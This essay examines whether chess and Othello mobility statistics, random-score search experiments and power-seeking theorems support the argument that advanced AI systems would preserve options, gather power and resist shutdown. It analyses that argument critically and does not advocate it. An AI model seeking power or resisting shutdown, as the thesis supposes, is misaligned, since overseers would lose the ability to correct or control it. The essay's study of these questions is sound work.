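# What board games show, and do not show, about AI systems keeping their options open

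## Mobility in board games and the argument about AI

Mobility, in chess and similar board games, is the number of legal moves a player has in a position. Writers on these games often measure it as one side's count minus the other's. The side with the higher count tends to win, and programs that search many moves ahead come to favour positions that give them more moves. Some writers on artificial intelligence take these facts as evidence for instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival, resources and open options, are useful for a very wide range of goals. If the claim holds for advanced AI systems, people should expect them to gather power and resist shutdown even if nobody gave them a goal that mentions either. How far a result about chess can support a claim about agents in the world depends on what the games show and how they differ from the settings in which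 AI systems act.

### A knight on three squares

In one chess position, White has a king on h1, a pawn on a4 and a knight, and Black has a king on h8 and a pawn on a5. The pawns block each other and each king can move to three squares, so Black has three legal moves, or a mobility of three. A knight in the corner on a1 can move to b3 or c2, which gives White five legal moves and a lead of two. A knight on d4, near the centre, has eight moves, which raises White's total to eleven and the lead to eight.

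The knight on d4 can reach both squares open to the cornered knight, b3 and c2, and six others. If the knight is on e4 instead, one square to the right, it again has eight moves and White's mobility is again eleven, but it can no longer reach b3 or c2. If White's best plan is to attack the pawn on a5 at once, the cornered knight can do so by moving to b3, but the knight on e4 cannot, despite having six more moves.

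d4 and e4 are equal if we only count moves. But the knight on d4 has all the moves of the cornered knight plus some others, a relation mathematicians call inclusion, while the knight on e4 has more moves than the cornered knight without having all the same ones. Only inclusion guarantees that a player with the longer list can do whatever they would have done with the shorter one. The extra moves therefore do no harm, at least while nobody else changes their behaviour because of them.

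Inclusion is rare in actual play because most choices in chess open some possibilities and close others. Even in this example, it holds only for the knight's moves. If White moves the king, the knight stays on d4 or a1, so the resulting positions are different.

### How a chess program chooses a move

In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 possible replies, which makes 400 lines of play after one move each. The number soon grows too large for any computer to search to the end. The standard way around this goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed that a program search a limited number of moves ahead, score the positions it finds there, and work backwards from their scores to choose a move.

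An evaluation function scores positions that the program cannot search to the end of the game. Hsu (2025) notes in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a set of university lecture slides, that a perfect evaluation function would need only three values, for win, draw and loss. An approximate one has a more or less continuous range of values and combines features such as material, pawn structure and mobility. Shannon's scale for material gives a queen nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one.

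Minimax works backwards from the scores to choose the move that leaves a player best off after the opponent's best reply. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reply in ways that leave White at +5 or −2. After the second, Black can leave White at +1 or 0. If Black replies as well as possible, White gets −2 from the first move and 0 from the second, so minimax selects the second. A program that looks further ahead repeats this step at every level, taking the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

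The assumption about Black is reasonable because chess is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Black's best reply is therefore always the worst one for White. (Tournaments award one point for a win and half a point each for a draw, so the total is always one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how anyone should play.) In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly agree, so the other player's best reply may be good for both sides. A program built to assume the worst reply would miss it.

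A programmer can make such a program favour mobility by awarding points for it in the evaluation function, but the preference can also emerge from the search itself. In experiments with random minimaxing, where random numbers replace the scores at the end of the search, programs that search further ahead still beat those that search less far, and they tend to reach positions with more available moves. The argument about AI relies mainly on results of this second kind, because nobody programmed the preference in.

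### Goals, means and power

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. An idealised chess player's terminal goal is to win, and mobility is at most a means to it, though the two are closely related. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Eliot Slater (1950) pointed out that checkmate leaves the opponent with no legal moves, and that a series of checks is dangerous because it leaves them with almost none. But a player who leaves the opponent with no legal moves without giving check only draws, by stalemate. Maximising the difference in mobility is therefore a different aim from winning, and at the end of a game the two can require different moves.

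Option preservation is the behaviour of choosing actions that leave many different outcomes reachable. Option value is the extra expected payoff from being able to decide later instead of committing now. A traveller who will hear tomorrow which of two roads is open gains by waiting at the fork today. If no news is coming and the traveller already knows which road is better, waiting has no option value and wastes a day.

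In this debate, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this as POWER, which takes the best payoff an agent could get for each goal from its present state onwards and averages these payoffs over a distribution of possible goals. POWER excludes the payoff of the present state, so it measures only influence over the future. A toy calculation shows how such an average grows with the number of options. Suppose each final outcome has an independent random value, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome can expect a value of 1/2. An agent that can pick the best of three can expect 3/4, and one that can pick the best of nine can expect 9/10.

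Mobility is at best a rough stand-in for power. It counts a player's next moves without considering where they lead. A chess game has only three possible results, so a player with forty legal moves may have no more control over the result than a player with twenty. If every move loses against good play, the player cannot prevent defeat by having more of them. POWER also averages over many goals, while a chess player has only one.

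The difference between including another situation's options and merely having more options also matters in a more general setting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what an observer can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown. Tarsney describes each situation by the set of lotteries open to the agent, meaning the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about by some strategy. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a random process that has no bias towards any outcome, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, such an agent is strictly more likely to choose the first situation than the second.

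The result weakens when the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, plus additions. Suppose one path gives outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. The other path leads to a choice between two lotteries, one giving A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, the other giving A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. Swapping the names of A and B makes the second path contain the first path's lottery plus one more. But like the knight on e4, the second path offers more options without the one that some agents want. Every agent that prefers A to B will take the first path, and a random agent is as likely to prefer A to B as the reverse, so the extra lottery makes no difference to the prediction.

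Other pairs of situations have no ranking by power that holds for agents in general. In a four-outcome version of Tarsney's proof, one situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest (utility 0 for the one, 1 for the others) has an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else (utility 1 for the one, 0 for the others) has 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so it prefers the second. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which situation a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations can predict agents' choices when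 we know nothing about their goals. This is a reason for caution about mobility, since counting moves ranks every pair of positions.

### The step from games to the world

People began to generalise from mobility almost as soon as they began to think about chess computers. Slater, who had found that the winners of master games held a growing lead in legal moves, ended the 1950 paper by speculating that the same might be true of many games "from draughts to war". Slater gave no data on draughts or war, and war, unlike a board game, involves allies, civilians and no agreed list of moves.

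David Xu made the connection to AI explicit in a comment on a forum post about power-seeking theorems. Xu started from the random-score experiments and argued that mobility matters in chess because it is a general resource, useful in all chess-like games whatever the player's goal. In support, Xu pointed to a chess variant in which each player tries to be checkmated. According to Xu, the first half of that game looks much like ordinary chess because both goals require a dominant position first.

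The best-known statement of the general thesis to which Xu linked mobility is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom says that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Earlier in the paper, he argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on one island. Someone who accepts this needs a way to predict what an agent will do without knowing its final goal, and the thesis is meant to provide one. Survival is the clearest example, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence.

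Written out, the inference from games to AI has four premises:

1. Positions with more options win more often.
2. They do so because options help whatever the goal.
3. The world resembles games in the relevant respects.
4. Capable agents pursue what helps their goals.

The conclusion is that capable agents with most goals will preserve their options.

Researchers can find out by counting whether positions with more options win more often, but it is harder to establish why. The stronger player, or the side with more pieces, may win because of that advantage and have more moves only as a by-product. Options may also help for a reason unrelated to the variety of goals a player might have. A chess player cannot fully predict the opponent, and a position with many good replies is safer against surprises. Mobility would then be valuable even to a player who only ever has one goal, and this would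 not show whether mobility is valuable for most goals.

The argument depends most on the claim that board games resemble the settings in which people worry about AI, and game results cannot provide evidence for that claim. Chess has one fixed goal, opposed payoffs, two players, closed rules, a definite end and usually the chance to play again. Most of those settings lack several of these features. Some of the differences may be harmless to the inference or even strengthen it, so each has to be assessed separately. The last premise is more about agents than environments, and it relies on unstated assumptions, because an agent can see that something would help one of its goals and still not pursue it.

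### Positions, goals and environments

"More options help" is a general statement, and people who agree with it may be generalising over quite different things.

Statistics from master games generalise over positions. The arrangement of the pieces varies, but the rules and the goal stay the same, since both players want to win. A researcher who adds another million games learns more about chess positions but nothing about what would help someone with a different aim.

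To generalise over goals, one holds the environment fixed and varies what the agent wants in it. Turner and colleagues proved a theorem of this type, which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) summarise in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* as showing that most reward functions in fully observable environments have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. (A reward function is a goal in numerical form, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.) In chess, this would mean keeping the board and the moves but changing the winning condition, so Xu's reversed variant is relevant and another collection of ordinary games is not. The random-score experiments don't vary the goal in this sense, because checkmate still decides who wins, although each set of random numbers might pass for a different goal. They measure how well the pursuit of arbitrary scores serves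 one particular goal.

Slater's phrase about draughts and war generalises across environments, and so does any inference from chess to a company's computer network. Such generalisations need evidence from many environments, chosen without regard to the answer they would give. Board games are a poor sample. People invented them and kept playing them partly because both sides face choices that matter at nearly every turn. A game that one good early commitment could settle would have attracted few players, but many situations in ordinary life are like that.

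Bostrom's phrase "wide range of final goals" generalises over goals, while his word "situations" could mean positions within one environment or whole environments. An argument can therefore move from a finding about thousands of chess positions to a claim about most goals in most environments without any step looking unjustified. Turner and Tadepalli are careful about this kind of generalisation. They note that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal, and they set out to prove results under weaker assumptions.

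### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

The conclusion of the inference can also be stronger or weaker. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that some values, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered. Bostrom's statement includes both Goal Realization and the claim that Goal Pursuit follows from it.

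Thorstad denies that it follows so easily. Agents have several goals and will not always advance one at the expense of the others. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Pursuing something also does not mean pursuing it without limit. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over the human race. Thorstad thinks most people would find such control unappealing even if they expected to succeed in getting it.

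Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic to the stronger claims. An agent that stands to gain a situation with strictly more lotteries may be willing to give something up or run a risk to get it, so usefulness has some effect on behaviour. Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power as such. If an observer knows nothing about an agent's preferences, a dislike of power-seeking is no more probable than a liking for it, and the agent may still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Thorstad and Tarsney disagree about whether ignorance is the right starting point. Thorstad argues that developers train AI systems in reasonably well-chosen, if imperfect, environments, and that a system's values are not a random draw from all possible values. Tarsney does not claim that the values are random, and allows that future systems might have values that disincline them to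 seek power.

Game results could in principle count for or against Goal Realization. If mobility raises the chances of winning across many positions, that supports Goal Realization for one goal. If mobility still helped after experimenters changed the winning condition, that would support it for more goals. A game in which extra moves regularly hurt the player who has them would be a counterexample to the idea that options always help, but Bostrom's thesis could survive a few such games because it applies to a wide range of situations, not all of them.

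Games offer much less support for Goal Pursuit. Programs that search deeply do move towards mobile positions, which is a kind of pursuit. But a chess program's only goal is to win, so by construction it does whatever raises its chances of winning. It never faces a choice like Thorstad's in the bank example, where a useful act conflicts with another value. Games therefore cannot show how an agent with competing values would behave. At most they show how strongly options would attract an agent without such values, and how far that applies to an AI system depends on how closely the system resembles a single-minded maximiser.

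Such results could not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A chessboard has no bystanders, and the rules reward taking away the opponent's moves. Researchers can measure how much a program will give up for mobility, for example whether it will sacrifice a pawn to free its pieces, but the pawn and the mobility are both means to the same win. How much harm to others an agent would accept in return for more options depends on its terminal goals.

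## What the mobility statistics measure

The claim that positions with more options win more often began with Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*. Using games from master tournaments and matches between 1914 and 1933, Slater compared each player's mobility, or number of legal moves, with the result. He wanted a simple scoring rule for a chess computer, so he needed to know how well mobility predicts the winner.

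### Slater's 380 games

Slater gave each kind of position a value, f(P) = (w − b)/(w + d + b), where w, d and b are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins that followed from it. If White won 50 of 100 games, drew 30 and lost 20, the value is 0.30. A one-pawn lead at move 20 had a value of +0.27 when White held it and −0.21 when Black did. But only 98 of 350 games had a material lead by that move, so a computer needed something other than material to guide it through the opening and early middlegame.

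For this Slater turned to 380 games that had reached move 20 with neither side ahead in material. The value of the position rose with White's mobility advantage, M, in nearly a straight line:

f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

M runs from −1 to +1, so it is probably the difference in legal moves divided by the two players' total. On that reading, if White has 40 moves and Black has 32, M is 8/72, or 0.11, and the line gives a value of 0.27, the same as for White's extra pawn. The constant, 0.086, is White's expected margin when mobility is equal, presumably because White moves first. A rise of 0.1 in M goes with about 17 more net wins for White per hundred games. The line can only hold for moderate leads, since above an M of about 0.55 it predicts more net wins for White than there are games.

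Slater also checked how well mobility sorts individual games into White wins, draws and Black wins. Random sorting gives an error of 89 points per hundred games. The error must be counted in points rather than games, because if the three results are equally common, a random guess is wrong only about 67 times in a hundred. The figure fits if confusing a win with a loss counts as two points and any mistake involving a draw counts as one. In a hundred games, random guesses would confuse wins with losses about 22 times and make about 44 mistakes involving a draw, for a total of about 89 points.

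Ranking the games by M at move 20 reduced the error to 63 points, and adding material to mobility reduced it to 55. (Material can only help if some of the games were uneven, so the 55 presumably covers more than the 380 games.) Slater called this efficiency "rather low". But even a perfect judge of the position at move 20 would make errors, because players go on to lose drawn positions and draw won ones. Slater estimated this error at 40 points per hundred, based on the world champion Alexander Alekhine's verdicts in games he annotated. If that is roughly the minimum, mobility alone removes 26 of the 49 points that any judgement of the position could. That is a respectable result for a rule that ignores where the moves lead, though the comparison is loose because the minimum comes from different games.

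The growing lead in moves that Slater found for winners is weaker evidence. It comes from 78 games, each won by move 40. A player who is about to lose has usually lost pieces or is under attack, and so has fewer moves whatever caused the losing position. The 380 games largely avoid this problem because Slater measured mobility while material was still level.

### Hartmann's 62,965 positions

The astronomer Dap Hartmann repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *How to Extract Relevant Knowledge from Grandmaster Games* (1987). He took 62,965 positions from grandmaster games, measured ten features that chess programs might use, and compared the averages for the eventual winners and losers. According to Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Hartmann found a strong correlation between a player's choices per move and the proportion of games won. Gomboc, Buro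 and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, report his finding that material contributed about as much to winning as all the other features combined, and that a lead of 1.5 pawns was decisive.

Slater's finding therefore holds up in a larger sample analysed differently. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because all the positions from one game share a winner. Hartmann also cautioned that the method shows whether a feature is relevant but does not reliably show how important it is compared with others.

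Levene and Fenner also note that Hartmann and his predecessors summarised individual moves and did not directly test how strongly winning is correlated with keeping mobility high for several moves in a row. That correlation is closer to the argument about AI than the statistics on individual moves are, because keeping options open is a way of behaving over time.

### Cause, by-product or sign

*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* (MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, 1950) records responses to Slater at the symposium where he presented the work. Alan Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He compared that inference to studying the laundry of men in various positions in life and deciding to get ahead by sending more shirts to the wash.

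The correlation could arise even if mobility did not help players win. Suppose the stronger player wins three games in four, and also has more legal moves at move 20 in three games in four. Suppose too that, for any given pair of players, having more moves does not affect the result. The side with more moves will still win 9/16 + 1/16 of the games, or 62.5%, because it is usually the stronger side. Slater reported no adjustment for the players' strength.

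Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before other signs of strategic advantage. This timing counts against the idea that players gain moves only after they have a visible advantage. It doesn't rule out a common cause, since a stronger player may make better moves from the start, and the move count may be the first measure to reflect them.

Mobility is also hard to separate from other things chess players value. Slater defined control of space as the number of squares in the opponent's half that a player can deny the opponent for at least one move, and found that it had a correlation of 0.83 with mobility. In a linear model, either measure therefore accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other. Slater welcomed this because one simple count could replace several complicated ones in a program, but such a close correlation also makes it hard to tell from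 game records which of the two wins games. Space may win games and bring extra moves with it, or it may be valuable only for the moves it provides. Development, which means bringing pieces off their starting squares, raises the same difficulty. A bishop shut in behind its own pawns has no moves, so developing it adds to mobility, but it also brings the bishop into the attack and clears the way for castling.

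The statistics can also understate what mobility does. Buro (1995) noted in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* that good players know which features matter and all try to maximise them. Those features then vary little in high-level games, so statistical methods give them small weights. To avoid this problem in Othello, Buro used about 60,000 games between early versions of two programs. Most of the games started from unbalanced openings, and some contained serious mistakes. In master games, therefore, differences in skill can inflate the apparent effect of mobility, but a real effect can also be hidden because every master pursues mobility.

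### Experiments that change the player or the moves

An experiment can remove differences in skill by playing a program against a copy of itself that differs only in whether it values mobility. Schaeffer and Marsland (1985), in *The Utility of Expert Knowledge*, did something close to this with their chess program Phoenix. They divided its knowledge into eight routines and played versions with different routines against each other. Each match had 20 games, with both versions taking White and Black from ten starting positions, and all versions searched five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. The program's estimated rating was 1110 with only basic tactics and 1786 with the full set of knowledge. The routine for space and mobility was the most useful to add first and accounted for almost half of the gain.

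These matches are much better evidence of cause than a table of master games, since the versions differed only in how they evaluated positions. But Schaeffer and Marsland put space and mobility, which Slater found closely correlated, in a single routine, so the matches cannot separate their effects. The ranking also depended on which other routines the program had. When they started with the complete program and took routines away, removing the one for weak pawns hurt its play most. They warned that the results might be specific to Phoenix and that, with 20 games per match, chance could have affected them.

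algerbrex, a developer of another chess program, reported in *What's mobility worth in your engine?* that a simple bonus for each piece's available moves gained about 30 rating points in games against the program's earlier self. On the usual Elo scale, that raises the expected score from 50% to about 54%. The gain is modest, but the test isolates the effect of mobility more cleanly than the Phoenix matches do.

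Othello helps separate mobility from being ahead on the board, because a player with many discs can have few moves or none. Players place discs and turn over any enemy discs trapped between the new disc and another of their own, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Paul Rosenbloom's report on the program Iago, *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, describes a 1981 tournament game in which Iago's opponent, The Moor, led by 32 discs to 2 after 30 moves but had completely lost its mobility. Iago could then control where The Moor moved, and won 51–13. In that game, at least, Iago's extra moves cannot have been a by-product of a lead in discs.

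Buro reports an Othello experiment in which Moriarty and Miikkulainen used an evolutionary process to train neural networks against fixed programs. After their best network learned to use mobility, it won 70% of its games against a program that had no mobility features, even though the network looked one move ahead and the program looked three. The network may have learned other things too, so mobility may not account for the whole margin. In a smaller test, with two games per pairing, Sannidhanam and Annamalai played single rules of thumb against each other in *An Analysis of Heuristics in Othello*. Taking corners beat all the other rules, and mobility roughly tied for second with stability, a measure of how safe discs are from being turned over.

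All these experiments change what a program prefers. A program that prefers mobile positions also gets their other features, including space, so a win does not show that having more moves caused it. To isolate the effect of the moves, an experimenter could remove some of them without changing the position. Two copies of a program would play from the same positions, and before each of one side's turns, a referee would strike out a random half of its legal moves without telling the other side. The pieces and the space they control would be unchanged, so worse results would be due to the missing options.

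The effect of the handicap would depend on how many good moves a position typically has. Suppose two players each have thirty moves, and the referee tosses a coin for each move to decide whether it is allowed. A player with only one good move loses it half the time, while a player with ten loses all of them only about once in a thousand turns. Both have a mobility of thirty, so the ordinary count doesn't show that the second player is better protected.

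### Solved games

Chess, checkers and Othello have no dice or hidden cards, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) distinguishes three degrees of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position but not how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy by which each player can secure that result, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, and Takizawa did the same for Othello, which has roughly 10^28 possible positions, with both games proving to be draws.

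A player who knows the true result after each available move does not need to count moves. Suppose one position offers forty moves and another two, and in each exactly one move wins. Both positions are won, and a perfect player makes the winning move in either. Levene and Fenner make the same point about programs, which would only need to look one move ahead if their evaluation function returned true scores. Mobility might still be correlated with the true result, because won positions might tend to have more moves. But someone who already knows that a position is won learns nothing more about the result of perfect play by counting its moves.

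Takizawa's program is an example of such a player. While more than 36 squares are empty, it looks up the result in a table, and after that it searches to the end of the game. Takizawa did use an approximate evaluation function while constructing the proof, to estimate which positions needed solving, but added more positions whenever an estimate turned out wrong, so the estimates saved work without affecting the answer.

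Very strong play can make the statistics uninformative even in a game that nobody has solved. Haworth and Cazenave report that all 56 games of a 2017 correspondence chess event ended in draws. For those games, f(P) is zero at every level of mobility, and the slope of Slater's line would be zero too. A researcher who studied only that event would conclude that mobility was unrelated to results.

Chess programs now also rely less on counting moves explicitly. In 2015 the developers of Stockfish, the leading program, were still adjusting a separate mobility bonus for each type of piece, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20151222-1002* (2015) records. Version 16.1 removed Stockfish's handwritten evaluation entirely, and the program now relies on neural networks. The networks may have learned something like mobility, but the program no longer has an explicit bonus for it.

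### Players who cannot calculate to the end

Mobility is thus a guide for players who cannot work out the result. One could reply that every real agent is such a player. Takizawa notes that even superhuman programs cannot solve the games they play, and a company or an AI agent faces far more possibilities than a chess player does. If so, the perfect-play argument applies only to an agent that will never exist, so it cannot show that real agents have no reason to keep options open.

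The opponent's limits matter as well as the agent's own. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for this old board game, which is a draw under perfect play. The program never makes a losing move from a drawn position, but it also ranks the draws by how hard they should be for the opponent to hold. In the standard version of the game, once the program can steer towards a particular ending with six stones against three, the opponent almost always makes a mistake before reaching it. So even a perfect player can gain by choosing among moves of equal value, as long as the opponent can err. The gain comes from making the opponent's task harder, which does not necessarily give the player more moves.

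The reply therefore restores the need for rules of thumb without supporting any particular one. The case for using mobility in chess rests on evidence about chess. In Othello, the more obvious rule of taking as many discs as possible fails badly, and people had to play the game to find that out. An agent that cannot calculate everything in some other environment needs a rule suited to that environment, and Slater's slope of 1.658 does not help identify it.

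Extra options also use up a player's limited capacity to calculate. When both sides have 40 moves instead of the 20 they start with, a program has four times as many pairs of move and reply to examine. I. J. Good, a statistician who took part in the same discussion as MacDonald and colleagues, estimated that a machine might need from a tenth of a second to a hundred years to analyse all forcing lines, and suggested that it examine fewer of them when short of time. When time is limited, having extra bad moves to examine can therefore leave a player worse off.

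In chess, everything needed to work out the result is on the board, and only a lack of computing power leaves the player uncertain. Better calculation should therefore reduce the need for a rule like mobility, although programs that give positions random scores still move towards mobile positions when they search deeper. Outside games, much of what an agent doesn't know depends on information that isn't available yet, such as next year's harvest or what a customer will want. The traveller waiting at the fork for news of the roads gains from keeping both open, however clever he is. That is a better reason for a highly capable agent to preserve options than anything in the chess statistics, which come from games where no such news arrives.

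## Why deeper search favours mobility even with random scores

A chess program that scores positions with random numbers has no information about chess beyond the rules. Beal and Smith (1994) found that such a program plays at random when it searches one ply, meaning a single move by one side. Its strength nevertheless rose rapidly as they increased the search depth. Chess programmers call this the Beal effect, and the argument about AI relies heavily on it.

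### The experiment and its control

A deeper search finds more checkmates, which is an advantage however the positions are scored. To cancel this advantage, Beal and Smith gave the opponent the same look-ahead. According to Ras, Isenberg and Claessens in the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, both players searched to the same depth, but one scored the positions there with random numbers and the other scored them all as zero. The second player could still see a forced mate, but otherwise all its moves scored equally and it chose among them at random. Levene and Fenner describe a similar precaution for matches between players searching to different depths, where the shallower player could recognise finished games as far ahead as the deeper one.

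The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* gives the other rules. The programs recognised stalemate and four endings with too little material to win, such as a king and knight against a bare king. They ignored the rules for draws by threefold repetition and after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. To prevent endless games, Beal and Smith stopped play after 200 moves and awarded the win to the side with more material, though games rarely lasted that long.

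At five plies the program was still very weak, but it won all 100 games against a random player. The wiki doesn't say whether that opponent could see checkmates coming. If it couldn't, some of the wins came from ordinary look-ahead and would have happened without the random numbers.

Random scores might also favour mobility only because they favour material. A queen has more moves than a pawn, so a side that keeps its queen usually has more choices. In a second experiment that bears on this, both players counted material, and one added a random number worth less than a pawn. At five plies, the player with the random addition scored 63%. When the programs followed each exchange of captures to its end before counting, that player scored 97%. These scores correspond to Elo leads of about 90 and 600 points.

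The random number was too small to outweigh a pawn, so the gain must come from something other than the material left at the end of the search, although mobile pieces may win material later. The 600 points are not comparable with the 30 that algerbrex gained from a mobility bonus, because algerbrex's program already used other chess knowledge, while Beal and Smith's control gave the same score to any two positions with equal material.

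A modern program with random scores can play surprisingly well. In *Questions for the Stockfish team* (2010), two chess programmers who post as BubbaTough and bob discussed a version of the program Crafty whose evaluation function returned only a random number. Bob, who developed Crafty, put its rating above 1800, roughly that of a good club player. He had discovered this after a complaint that Crafty's weakest setting was far too strong. The rest of the search was unchanged and still recognised mates and draws, so the random numbers may not account for all of this strength. Measuring their contribution would require playing this version against one that scores every position as zero.

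### From one ply to three

At one ply, the program gives each legal move a random number and plays the move with the highest number, so every move is equally likely.

In a two-ply search, the program scores the positions that follow the opponent's reply. Suppose White must choose between a move that leaves Black 10 replies and another that leaves 30. The program gives each of the 40 resulting positions an independent random score between 0 and 1, and assumes that Black will choose the lowest. The lowest score tends to be lower when Black has more replies, averaging 1/11 for 10 replies and 1/31 for 30.

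White picks the move whose lowest score is higher, so it avoids the move that leads to the lowest of all 40 scores. Each of the 40 is equally likely to be the lowest, and 30 of them follow the second move, so White picks the first move with probability 30/40, or 0.75. In general, White picks a move that leaves q₁ replies over one that leaves q₂ with probability q₂/(q₁ + q₂).

A two-ply search therefore favours moves that restrict the opponent, but it gives White no reason to want choices of its own, because White does not move again before the positions are scored. The forum comment that connected these experiments with AI gets this case backwards. It describes a two-ply search as picking moves in proportion to the number of replies they allow, which would give the move with 30 replies a probability of 0.75 instead of the correct 0.25.

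A search three plies deep includes White's next turn, so it favours moves that leave White more choices. If White has two moves, Black has only one legal reply to each, and White then has 30 choices after the first move and 10 after the second, White picks the first with probability 30/40. This is because White takes the highest of the 40 random scores, and 30 of them follow the first move.

More replies for Black can make this preference much stronger. Suppose Black has 20 replies to either move, and each reply leaves White 30 choices after the first move but only 10 after the second. White now picks the first move about 99% of the time. Black looks for a reply that keeps even White's best score low, but such a reply is rare when each one leaves White 30 random scores to choose from.

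The effect also depends on having enough different scores. With 100 possible scores, a player with 10 moves has about a 10% chance that at least one gets the top score, and a player with 40 moves has a 33% chance. With only ten possible scores, the chances are 65% and 99%, so both players will usually find a top score and the search distinguishes less between them. Bob reported that cutting Crafty's range to ten values weakened its play.

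### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner generalised this reasoning in 2001 to searches of any depth. In their terms, one move dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it leaves the opponent no more choices and the mover no fewer. The domination is strict if at least one of these numbers differs. Their domination theorem states that a strictly dominating move is more likely to come out best under random scores, however many different scores there are.

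The proof begins with two moves that lead to different numbers of choices at only one later turn. Fewer choices for Black or more for White at that turn make high scores there more likely, and Levene and Fenner show that minimax preserves this advantage as it works back to the current move. For moves that differ at several turns, they construct a sequence of imaginary moves in between, each differing from the next at one turn. Each step raises the probability of a high score, so the last move is more likely to score high than the first.

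In their example, move *a* leaves the opponent 2 replies and then gives the mover 3 choices after each, while move *b* leaves 3 replies and then 2 choices after each. Move *a* dominates because it gives the opponent fewer replies and the mover more choices. Each move leads to six final positions, making twelve in all. If each position can score high or low, there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways to score them.

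Move *a* scores high if each of its two groups of three contains at least one high score, which has probability (7/8)², or 49/64. Move *b* needs a high score in each of its three pairs, which has probability (3/4)³, or 27/64. A move is among the best if it scores high or if both moves score low. That makes *a* among the best in 3,691 cases and *b* in 2,283. Those counts add up to more than 4,096 because the moves tie in 1,878 cases. If the program breaks ties at random, it plays *a* 67% of the time. With continuous scores, where ties don't occur, it plays *a* about 75% of the time.

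The effect here comes from who gets to choose at each turn. The same forum comment instead explains the effect at greater depths by the number of final positions, arguing that a branch with more of them is more likely to contain the most extreme score. That cannot explain the effect here, because *a* and *b* lead to six final positions each.

Domination is also a weaker relation than the inclusion in the knight on d4 example, since a dominating move needs only better numbers. Better numbers are enough here because the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, so every final position is equally likely to be the best one for the program.

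In *An Answer*, a letter to a computer chess journal, Beal (1994) suggested that in very deep searches, random scores might work better than counting moves directly. This is because a program that counts moves directly does so only where its search ends, while random scores respond to the number of moves at every depth of the search.

### When neither move dominates

Suppose *b* leaves the opponent only one reply, after which the mover again has 2 choices. Then *b* restricts the opponent more than *a* does but gives the mover fewer choices, so neither dominates. With two possible scores, *a* is still ahead, being among the best moves in 211 of 256 cases against 207 for *b*. With three possible scores, *b* is ahead, being among the best moves in 4,802 of 6,561 cases against 4,562 for *a*. Levene and Fenner report that *b* stays ahead for every larger number of scores.

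With continuous scores, *a* beats *b* with probability

∫₀¹ 2x(1 − x³)² dx = 1 − 4/5 + 1/4 = 0.45.

Here (1 − x³)² is the probability that *a* scores above x, and 2x is the probability density of *b*'s score. The usual measure of mobility, one's own moves minus the opponent's, cannot predict this result because it gives 3 − 2 = 1 for *a* and 2 − 1 = 1 for *b*. The program's preference also changed when the scale went from two scores to three, although the positions stayed the same.

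In *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, Levene and Fenner (2023) studied another case without domination. One move leads to open positions, where both players have many choices at every turn, and the other to closed positions, where both have few. If the search is deep enough and the scale of scores fine enough, the program almost always picks the open position when it searches an odd number of plies and the closed one when it searches an even number. The effect begins at shallow depths. With three choices per turn in the open position and two in the closed one, White picks the open position 40% of the time at two plies and 56% at three.

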